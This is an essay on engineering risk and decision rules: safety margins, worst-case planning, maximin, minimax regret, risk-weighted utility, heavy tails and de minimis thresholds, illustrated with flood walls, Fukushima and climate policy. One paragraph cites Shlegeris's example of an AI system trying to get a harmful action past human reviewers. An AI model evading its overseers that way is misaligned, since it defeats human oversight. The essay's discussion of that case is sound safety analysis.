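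| New, but with familiar technology, little time pressure, and safety ahead of cost | about 1 | 1 in 200 |
| New technology and significant time pressure, but safety still ahead of cost | about 2 | 1 in 300 |
| New technology and significant time pressure, with cost or schedule at least equal to safety | about 4 | 1 in 500 |
| Technology well beyond experience, extreme time pressure, and cost or schedule well ahead of safety | up to 9 | 1 in 1,000 |

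The multiples come mainly from the Shuttle and three older rocket families, so each row depends on very few programmes, and the paper offers them only as rough guidelines. Managers also have a reason to avoid the largest margin, because to apply it they would have to state in writing that they put the schedule ahead of safety.

A multiple can also be far too small when the calculated risk is tiny. With *r* equal to 4, one in a billion becomes 5 in a billion, while Ord and colleagues' example turns it into one in a million. The results differ because using a multiple means assuming that unknown risks shrink along with known ones. Benjamin and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that repairs often reduce risks other than the one they target. After the *Columbia* accident, for example, astronauts began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for damage from foam, and the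 photographs could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. But they concede that a repair aimed narrowly at one known failure does not reduce the unknown risks. A multiple is therefore reasonable for risks around 1 in 100, where the data come from, but a poor guide once engineers have lowered the calculated risk by adding one backup after another.

A safety factor, like the threefold strength of the bridge in Feynman's example, is an older kind of margin that does not require a probability. The spare strength covers even an arithmetic mistake of up to a factor of three, and nobody has to estimate how likely such a mistake is. The FAA lists safety factors among its design principles as a way to allow for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions".

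In terms of Ord and colleagues' formula, a second team of reviewers reduces the probability that the argument is flawed, while a safety factor reduces the probability of disaster if it is. The best reason to keep safety factors even where engineers can calculate probabilities is that the spare strength still protects against failure when the model behind the calculation is somewhat wrong.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that a safety factor works only when engineers can identify the stress, such as weight or pressure, and the system gets steadily closer to failure as that stress rises. Software rarely behaves this way. A program may handle a million cases correctly and then fail on an odd combination of inputs, and nobody can make it "three times stronger" against that. Even for a cable, a safety factor of three doesn't prevent a hook from coming unfastened. The extra strength must also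 remain unused, which NASA overlooked when it counted the uneroded part of a damaged O-ring as a safety factor.

### When someone is looking for the weak point

The rarity of a weak point may offer no protection against an opponent who is trying to cause a failure. Suppose one input in a trillion crashes a program. Users who together enter a thousand random inputs a day would hit it once in about 2.7 million years on average. An attacker who has read the code and found the flaw needs one try. Ord and colleagues mention a real bug of this general type in a widely used search routine that came with the Java programming language. It appeared only when the routine searched very large lists, and it went unnoticed for nine years. Someone could have triggered it deliberately by supplying such a list.

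The useful questions are then whether anyone is likely to attack and how hard the weak point is to find. Rarity still helps against an attacker who can only guess. A modern encryption key may be one of about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and trying them all at a trillion a second would take around 10¹⁹ years. The cipher becomes unsafe when someone discovers a shortcut, even if very few keys work.

Some natural processes also cause failure at the weakest point. Rising water flows over the lowest stretch of a dike, and a heavy load breaks the weakest link of a chain, so an engineer who knows only the average height or strength knows very little about the danger. Unlike an attacker, though, water doesn't adapt when the engineer raises the low stretch.

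Planners sometimes assume the worst even when they have no opponent, and their reasons can be quite different. Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, separates several that people tend to confuse. One is generality, since a method that works under the worst assumption also works under any milder one. When cryptographers invented a way for strangers to exchange secret messages, they assumed that an eavesdropper could read everything sent over the line, though they did not believe this was usually true. Watertight doors at Fukushima would have had a similar advantage over a sea wall.

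Another reason to plan for bad scenarios is that extra work may do more good in them. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as effort increases. On the standard version of that curve, a little more effort raises a success probability *q* in proportion to *q*(1 − *q*). This product is 0.25 when the odds are even and about 0.01 when success is 99 percent likely, so the same work raises the chance of success about 25 times as much at even odds. Someone who expects things to go well may therefore sensibly prepare for a worse scenario than she expects, though by the same reasoning someone who thinks failure almost certain should work on better scenarios than she expects. Shlegeris adds that people tend to plan too optimistically, and that a hundred unlikely scenarios may together deserve attention that none would get alone, which is the accumulation problem again.

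Shlegeris's main example comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Suppose ten clever people check the proposed actions of an AI system that is trying to get something harmful past them. The system will probably find an action whose danger they miss, even if most possible actions are harmless. Training, by contrast, is not a search for harmful systems, so the risk depends on how common they are among the systems it might produce. If half of those are safe, the developers have about an even chance of getting a safe one. Shlegeris says he had been confusing the two cases until shortly before he wrote the essay.

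One reviewer fairly criticised the essay as a list with "no clear through-line", but a suggestion by Mary Phuong, which Shlegeris includes at the end, supplies much of the missing order. She separates reasons to *believe* that things will go badly from reasons to *work on* the cases where they do. The presence of an opponent is a reason to believe it, and so is a situation in which most outcomes are bad. Generality and the value of extra work are only reasons to prepare. An engineer who designs for a flood over the crest of a dam may have either kind of reason, but only the first kind implies that the flood is more likely than the records suggest.

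## Rules that plan for the worst outcome, and where they stop

An engineer's rule for choosing between designs can also lead her to prepare for an unlikely flood, whatever probability she assigns to it. Van Dantzig's rule is to minimise expected cost, which weights each outcome by its probability. Other rules consider only the worst outcome, or give it extra weight. Their defenders think this is sensible when nobody knows the probabilities, or when the people at risk never agreed to the risk.

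### Three rules and two walls

The city that had to choose between a wall of 2.30 metres and one of 3.91 metres did not know how much protection each extra metre would give. These are the total costs from the earlier example, in millions of dollars, with a column for regret, the extra cost of having chosen the wrong wall:

| Wall | Cost if height works well | Cost if height works poorly | Largest regret |
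|---|---|---|---|
| 2.30 m | 140 | 365 | 119 |
| 3.91 m | 197 | 246 | 56 |

If *q* is the probability that height works poorly, the low wall's expected cost is 140 + 225*q* and the high wall's is 197 + 49*q*. The high wall is cheaper when *q* exceeds about 32 percent.

Maximin compares only the worst cases, 365 and 246, and selects the high wall without using *q*. *Minimax regret* selects the option whose largest shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. It compares 119 with 56 and also selects the high wall without using *q*.

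Maximin and minimax regret can disagree. If a flood would do only $1 billion of damage, the city chooses between walls of 1.15 and 1.61 metres. Maximin still picks the higher wall, because its worst total is $130 million, compared with $137 million for the lower one. Minimax regret picks the lower wall, because building too high would waste $8 million and building too low only $6 million. Regret also depends on which options are available. If the city with $10 billion at stake can build to any height, minimax regret picks a wall of 3.12 metres, which keeps the largest regret to about $21 million, while maximin still picks 3.91 metres.

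People who favour caution disagree about which rule expresses it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes an example by Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying and nobody knows why. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary, or might fail, and would in any case harm animals that drink there. Hansson counts the lake's death as a loss of 12 and the harm to animals as a loss of 5. Treatment could end in a loss of 17, while doing nothing could lose at most 12, so the maximin choice is to do nothing. Neglecting a treatment that would have worked leaves the outcome 7 worse than it could have been, while giving a useless one leaves it only 5 worse, so the minimax regret choice is to treat. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, and prefers maximin. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it also accounts for the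 benefits people give up.

### When it makes sense to ignore probability

Maximin owes much of its fame in philosophy to John Rawls, who asked in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. He argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible. He did not recommend the rule for decisions in general, and set out special conditions under which it is reasonable. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adapted these in 2006 into a rule for environmental threats. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions:

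- Nobody can find the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
- The decision-makers care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- All the outcomes considered are realistic.

When TEPCO decided in 2008 whether to protect the Fukushima plant against a 15.7-metre tsunami, its only probability came from a forecast that the forecasters themselves had given a low confidence grade. TEPCO therefore roughly met the condition that reliable probabilities be unavailable. The owner of the Key Bridge did not, because it could have calculated a probability from traffic counts and a published formula. Most engineering decisions fall somewhere between these two, and a rough probability may be enough to settle them. For example, the city with the two walls only needs to know whether *q*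 is above or below 32 percent.

How much TEPCO stood to gain above the guaranteed minimum by skipping a precaution depends on the precaution. Going without watertight doors saved it only their price, which was probably small compared with the value of the plant. Shutting the plant down until a sea wall was ready would have meant losing years of electricity. Gardiner's rule therefore supports the doors more strongly than the shutdown, which agrees with common sense. The economist Jonathan Aldred has proposed a stricter reading of the rule, on which no gain could make up for a bad enough outcome.

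The condition about unacceptable outcomes is harder for engineers to meet than it looks. Three melted reactor cores are clearly unacceptable, but under maximin the doors are the right choice only if they rule out a meltdown, and an earthquake might have wrecked the cooling system in some other way. If a meltdown is still possible with the doors, the worst outcome of buying them is a meltdown plus the price of the doors. Under maximin, buying them is then the wrong choice, just as treating the lake is.

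The same thing happens with the flood wall. The totals in the table are expected costs, averaged over years with and without floods. If the city instead compares single outcomes, the worst one without a wall is a $10 billion flood, and the worst one with the high wall is the same flood after spending about $196 million on the wall, so a city following strict maximin would build nothing. Most real protection makes a disaster less likely without making it impossible, so planners who want maximin to favour protection have to take probability into account, as the table does.

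The last condition, realism, excludes a meteorite striking the crest of a dam. But "realistic" is hard to define without using the probabilities that are supposed to be missing. David Resnik, whose version of the precautionary principle the encyclopedia also describes, would ask whether there are scientific arguments for the threat, such as a precedent or an analogy. A Bureau of Reclamation team does something similar when it argues that a failure mode is not credible. This can work well for known mechanisms, but it would probably have excluded the magnitude-9 earthquake of 2011, which nearly all Japanese seismologists did not foresee.

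Gardiner (2004) applied three of the conditions to climate change. Some possible outcomes are catastrophic, nobody knows the probability of abrupt changes, and one estimate put the cost of stabilising emissions at only 2 percent of world production. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, reply that Rawls's conditions belong to a thought experiment with one decision-maker and two well-defined options. Climate policy has many decision-makers, and nobody knows in detail what a working energy system without carbon emissions would look like. This objection has less force for a single dam, which has one owner and a few designs. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and denies that any one rule can capture precaution, citing the variety of safety practices in navigation.

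### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi thought that maximin fails even in everyday choices. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago, which she would have to fly to. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so under maximin she must take the dull job, no matter how safe the flight is or how much she prefers the Chicago job. By the same rule, she could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

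Harsanyi's basic objection is that maximin makes a decision depend entirely on an unlikely event "regardless of how little probability" people give it. In the flood-wall example, if the chance that height works poorly is only 1 percent, maximin still requires the high wall, which adds about $55 million to the expected cost. It would require the same wall if the chance were one in a million.

Rawls replied that he meant maximin for the basic structure of a society, not for small-scale choices. Harsanyi did not think this helped. In one of his examples, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients. Harsanyi pointed out that a health service dividing its budget among hundreds of thousands of patients faces the same question, and he asked at what number of people the principles of morality were supposed to change.

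Gardiner's conditions are a better reply, because they exclude the Chicago case. Airlines have good data on crashes, and the traveller cares a great deal about what she could gain. Harsanyi had already answered Rawls's version of this defence. He granted that maximin sometimes gives reasonable advice, but only where its advice is nearly the same as that of maximising expected utility, the sum of each outcome's value weighted by its probability. On this view maximin is a useful shortcut. A city that is sure *q* is well above 32 percent can build the high wall without estimating *q* more precisely. Harsanyi accepted maximin as an approximation in studies of taxation.

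The two sides still disagree about what a city should do when it can't say whether *q* is 10 percent or 60 percent. Harsanyi would tell it to act on its best guess. A defender of maximin would say that the city should not let people's lives depend on a number it has more or less invented. For the flood wall, at least, the city can rely less on the guess by calculating the break-even value of *q* and asking whether the evidence suggests *q* is above or below it.

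### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak has a middle position. In her view, two people can agree about how good each outcome is and how likely it is, and still reasonably disagree about how much the bad outcomes should count. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, calls her rule *risk-weighted expected utility*. It starts with the worst outcome, which is guaranteed as a minimum, and adds each possible improvement on it. For outcomes ranked from worst, *x*₁, to best, *x*ₙ,

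REU = u(*x*₁) + r(*p*₂)[u(*x*₂) − u(*x*₁)] + … + r(*p*ₙ)[u(*x*ₙ) − u(*x*ₙ₋₁)]

Here u measures how good an outcome is, and *p*ᵢ is the chance of getting at least outcome *x*ᵢ. The function r represents a person's attitude to risk. If r(*p*) = *p*, the formula is ordinary expected utility. If r(*p*) = *p*², an improvement with an 80 percent chance counts for only 64 percent of its value.

Suppose the city uses *p*², counts a dollar saved as equally valuable at every level of cost, and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that height works poorly. It starts from each wall's worst cost and subtracts 64 percent of the possible saving:

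Low wall: 365 − 0.64 × 225 = 221

High wall: 246 − 0.64 × 49 ≈ 215

The city chooses the high wall, even though its expected cost is about $207 million, compared with $185 million for the low wall. With this attitude to risk, the city switches to the high wall when *q* passes about 18 percent instead of 32 percent. Unlike a city that follows maximin, it still builds the low wall if the bad case is unlikely enough.

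A review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the kind of choice that motivates the book's theory. A reasonable person might prefer a safe option to a risky one but, given two long shots, accept a slightly lower chance of winning in return for a better prize. Ordinary expected utility theory can't account for both preferences, no matter how the person values the prizes. Both are consistent with giving extra weight to a guaranteed minimum outcome.

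The main objection is that people who follow Buchak's rule can accept a sure loss or turn down a sure gain. Suppose a woman who uses *p*² owns two tickets, one that pays $10 if a coin lands heads and another that pays $10 if it lands tails. Each ticket alone is worth $2.50 to her, since 0.5² × 10 = 2.5. If someone offers $3 for each and she decides on each sale separately, she gives up a certain $10 for $6.

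Buchak denies that any such argument shows her rule to be irrational. Elsewhere she says that people should evaluate a series of choices as a whole, and a woman who did so would see that the two tickets together guarantee $10 and would keep them. This is a good reply, but it makes the rule harder for an organisation to use. A department that reviews one bridge at a time may reject a gamble that the agency would accept if it looked at a thousand bridges together. Over that many independent cases, the results come close to the average, so a cautious agency and a neutral one would usually make the same choice.

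### Irreversible losses and people who did not consent

An irreversible loss may call for extra caution, but not always for extra building. A city can later raise a wall that turns out too low, but it can't recover the money it spent on one that is too high. If height works poorly, each year with the low wall instead of the high one adds $8 million of expected damage, partly offset by about $3 million of interest on money the city has not yet spent. If raising the wall later costs the same per metre and the city will learn within about 16 years how well height works, the low wall's largest regret falls below $56 million, and the low wall becomes the minimax-regret choice. But flood deaths in the meantime can't be undone, so the city should count them in full before it decides to wait.

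Some losses also leave no chance of recovery. LSE's *Risky Business* reserves the precautionary principle for threats of total and irreversible ruin, such as extinction, and leaves local risks to ordinary risk management. Averages can mislead when ruin is possible. For example, a bet with a 90 percent chance of adding 50 percent to a player's fortune and a 10 percent chance of wiping it out has an expected gain of 35 percent per round. After staking everything on each of 20 rounds, a player has an expected fortune of about 400 times the original, but only about a 12 percent chance of having any money left.

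This is a strong argument against staking everything repeatedly. It applies less well to an agency with hundreds of dams, which could lose one and repair the rest. Such an agency can mostly account for irreversibility by counting the whole loss and placing some value on being able to change course. Separate rules for ruin are easier to defend when the loss would fall on a whole society. For example, in a climate argument that Steigleder and colleagues discuss, Henry Shue warned that a weak policy on emissions might be "the last gamble possible".

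Another reason to plan for the worst is that the people at risk may not have agreed to the risk, like a family living below a dam. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that when we decide for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that a reasonable person could have. In her example, a carpool driver finds that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but she doesn't need it to stop and fix the belts, even if that makes them late.

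In Buchak's simplified climate example, an industrious policy gives future people a 5 percent chance of disaster, valued at −10,000, and a 95 percent chance of prosperity, valued at 500. A precautionary policy cuts the chance of disaster to 1 percent but lowers the value of the good outcome to 0. The industrious policy has the higher expected utility, −25 against −100. But with the risk function r(*p*) = *p*^2.5, which is close to the most cautious attitude Buchak considers reasonable, its risk-weighted value is about −764, against −248 for the precautionary policy. Future people can't tell us their attitude to risk, so she concludes that we owe them the precautionary policy. Maximin ranks the two policies equally, because the same disaster is possible under both.

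Buchak admits that her limit on reasonable caution is speculative. She also can't fully explain why people may complain of too much risk on their behalf but not of too little. Her principle has less force when the people at risk can speak for themselves. For example, residents of a town below a dam can hold a vote, and they might prefer a cheaper dam and a new hospital.

Consent can't be an absolute requirement either. According to Steigleder and colleagues, theories of risk that start from individual rights tend to forbid imposing any risk on anyone, which would rule out most driving. The Dutch limit on each person's risk of dying in a flood is a workable compromise. It protects people who would otherwise bear an unusually high risk so that everyone else could save money, without giving each of them a veto.

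### When the expected loss has no limit

So far every loss has had a known size. Suppose instead that a region suffers a $1 million flood once in 10 years, a $10 million flood once in 100 years, and so on, with each tenfold larger loss being ten times rarer. Each size adds $100,000 a year to the expected loss. If the largest possible flood does $10 billion of damage, there are five sizes and the total is $500,000 a year. Floods rarer than 1 in 1,000 years account for two fifths of that. If there were no largest flood, the total would have no limit. Such a distribution has a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of extreme events falls slowly as their size grows.

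In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that something similar can happen even when analysts start from a distribution without a heavy tail. He called this result his "dismal theorem". Under a normal distribution with a known spread, an outcome five standard deviations below average has a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million. But analysts have to estimate the spread from limited data, and it might be larger than they think. Allowing for this turns the normal distribution into a Student's t distribution. With about ten observations, the chance of the same outcome rises to roughly 1 in 3,700, and the two estimates differ by an even larger factor further out in the tail.

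Weitzman combined this with a standard assumption in economics, that an extra dollar matters more to people the poorer they are. He asked how much present consumption a society would give up to guarantee itself one extra unit in the future. If *y* is the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's, the answer is

E(M) = β ∫ e^(−*ηy*) f(*y*) d*y*

where β discounts the future, *η* measures how quickly the value of an extra unit rises as people get poorer, and f is the probability distribution of *y*. As *y* falls toward economic collapse, the exponential term grows much faster than the probability f shrinks. The integral is therefore infinite, however many observations the analysts have, as long as the number is finite. Strictly, the theorem is about the value of one more unit of consumption, though similar reasoning can make the total expected loss unbounded too.

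Weitzman did not believe a society should give up everything to prevent climate change. He removed the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, based on the value people place on survival. If that value is 100 times yearly consumption, the floor is about 1 percent of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1 percent. With his choice of *η* = 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth 100 times as much at the lower floor as at the higher one. The policy advice could then depend mainly on a number nobody knows. Weitzman warned that analysts can't cut off the extreme cases of a heavy tail and know that they have lost little, as they can with a thin tail. Weitzman (2011) later said he was far more committed to these basic ideas than to the technical details.

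William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected mainly to the theorem's assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he points out that the theorem requires people to regard zero consumption as infinitely bad. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of it hitting the Earth had a million zeros after the decimal point. Real societies accept some tiny risks of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive.

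He also showed that the tail has to be heavy enough. In his simplified version, the probability of very low consumption *c* falls in proportion to *c*^*k*, and the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite if *k* + 1 is greater than *η*. Nordhaus estimated *k* from falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimates were about 4.2 for falls of more than 15 percent and 2.4 for falls of more than 70 percent. For the expected value to be infinite when *k* is 3, *η* would have to be at least 4, which is twice the value Weitzman chose.

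The data are weaker evidence than the asteroid example. No country's history since 1950 includes a collapse of the whole world economy, and Weitzman argued that we can learn little about such events from past experience. The largest falls in the sample also come from very few countries.

Nordhaus also points out that Weitzman's theorem contains no policies, so a huge expected loss doesn't by itself determine what to do. If nothing could stop the very largest asteroids, they should not affect how much a government spends on stopping smaller ones. Most structures can also do only limited damage. A dam can't destroy more than the valley below it and whatever depends on that valley. Weitzman accepted that his problem does not arise when strong prior knowledge limits the total damage. For a dam, a heavy tail is therefore a reason to include very rare floods in the calculation, but not to spend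 without limit.

### Where to stop

Planners still have to leave some things out, if only because they have limited time. Nordhaus suggests a way to find out whether they have left out too much. Suppose engineers writing a building code ignore earthquakes rarer than 1 in 100 a year and conclude that nobody should build within 100 metres of a fault. They can then repeat the analysis for 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and so on. If the distance hardly changes, they can stop. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the answer depends on the cut-off, and they need a better reason for choosing it.

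A simpler approach is a *de minimis threshold*, a probability below which planners ignore a risk. The name comes from a legal maxim that courts do not concern themselves with trifles. With a threshold, planners don't have to analyze every disaster someone can imagine. They also don't have to act on a tiny probability because someone has described a loss large enough to make action seem necessary.

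Planners can make almost any risk fall below a threshold by dividing it up. The Key Bridge had about one chance in 1.3 million of collapsing each time a ship passed. An owner who ignored anything below one in a million per passage would have ignored this risk, although the yearly risk was almost 30 times the recommended limit. Similarly, a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year that a flood will overtop a dam can be divided into 20 risks of 1 in 2 million, one for each range of flood heights. This can happen without dishonesty, because a careful analyst tends to divide a problem into smaller parts than a careless one.

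An obvious fix is to apply the threshold to the total risk, as the British regulators did when they set a limit for all of an aircraft's systems together and then divided it among them. But someone still has to choose whether the total covers one flight or an aircraft's whole life, one bridge or every bridge in the country. At a large enough scale hardly any risk is negligible, so the threshold no longer saves any work.

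Dividing a risk among people causes another problem. Suppose a factory's emissions will certainly kill one person in a city of 10 million, and nobody can tell which. Each resident's risk is 1 in 10 million, so a threshold of one in a million per person would let the owner ignore a certain death. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that such thresholds either make people ignore risks they should not ignore, including a sure death, or require more information and calculation than ordinary people can manage. They conclude that thresholds have no place in a theory of how people ought to decide. Planners could still use them to save time, provided they check now and then what they have been leaving out.

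Giving up thresholds altogether also creates a problem, as Beckstead and Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). Suppose a programme is certain to save a million lives. A second programme that has a 99.9 percent chance of saving ten million seems better. A third, which saves a hundred million with a chance 99.9 percent as large as the second's, seems better still. After about 20,700 such steps, the chance of success is one in a billion. If each step is an improvement, and a series of improvements always ends in something better than the start, then the last programme, which will almost certainly save nobody, is better than the one that is certain to save a million people.

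Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to either refuse one of the steps, turning down a vast gain because the chance of getting it is slightly smaller, or deny that a series of improvements makes things better overall. Both choices are uncomfortable, but the argument depends on stakes that soon exceed anything physically possible, and a dam's owner can stop long before that.

When an engineering project's possible losses are limited, a cut-off based on expected loss is easier to defend than one based on probability alone. But the planner should first allow for the chance that the calculation is wrong, because doing so can make a seemingly negligible expected loss large enough to justify a cheap precaution. She should also add together risks that the same precaution would reduce, because otherwise she could still dismiss them one at a time.

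### Worst cases on both sides

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more generally to planning for the worst. As Buchak describes his view, people focus on how bad a harm would be and give too little attention to its probability, and the precautionary principle turns this common error into government policy. Buchak replies that giving bad outcomes extra weight is not in itself an error. In her theory, a cautious person still gives a disaster less weight as it becomes less likely, though not in strict proportion to its probability. She agrees with Sunstein that people often estimate probabilities badly, and her rule doesn't justify bad estimates.

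Her reply works for risk-weighted utility but not for maximin, which ignores probability by design. The security writer Bruce Schneier made a similar objection in a 2010 essay, *Worst-Case Thinking*. He complained that people who think this way consider the risks of a decision but not its benefits, and expect anyone who proposes an action to prove that a nightmare is impossible. He added that worst-case thinking can support either side of an argument. For example, a nuclear plant could melt down, but a country that doesn't build one could run out of electricity and fall into disorder.

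Sunstein also argues that a strong precautionary principle would forbid every course of action, including doing nothing, because each could lead to some disaster. Steigleder and colleagues take the danger of climate change very seriously, but they make the same point about climate policy. They accuse other ethicists of treating climate change as the only catastrophe to consider, and warn that the measures against it may also carry catastrophic risks. For instance, a government that closed its coal plants before it had a reliable replacement might cut off power to hospitals and water pumps.

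Gardiner's conditions partly answer this objection, because they allow maximin only when the cautious option has an acceptable worst case. The planner has to look for that worst case as hard as she looks for the others, and by the same standard of realism. If the designers of the Fermi 1 reactor had listed the worst outcomes with and without their safety liner, they would have found a meltdown in both cases. To choose, they would still have had to estimate which meltdown was more likely.
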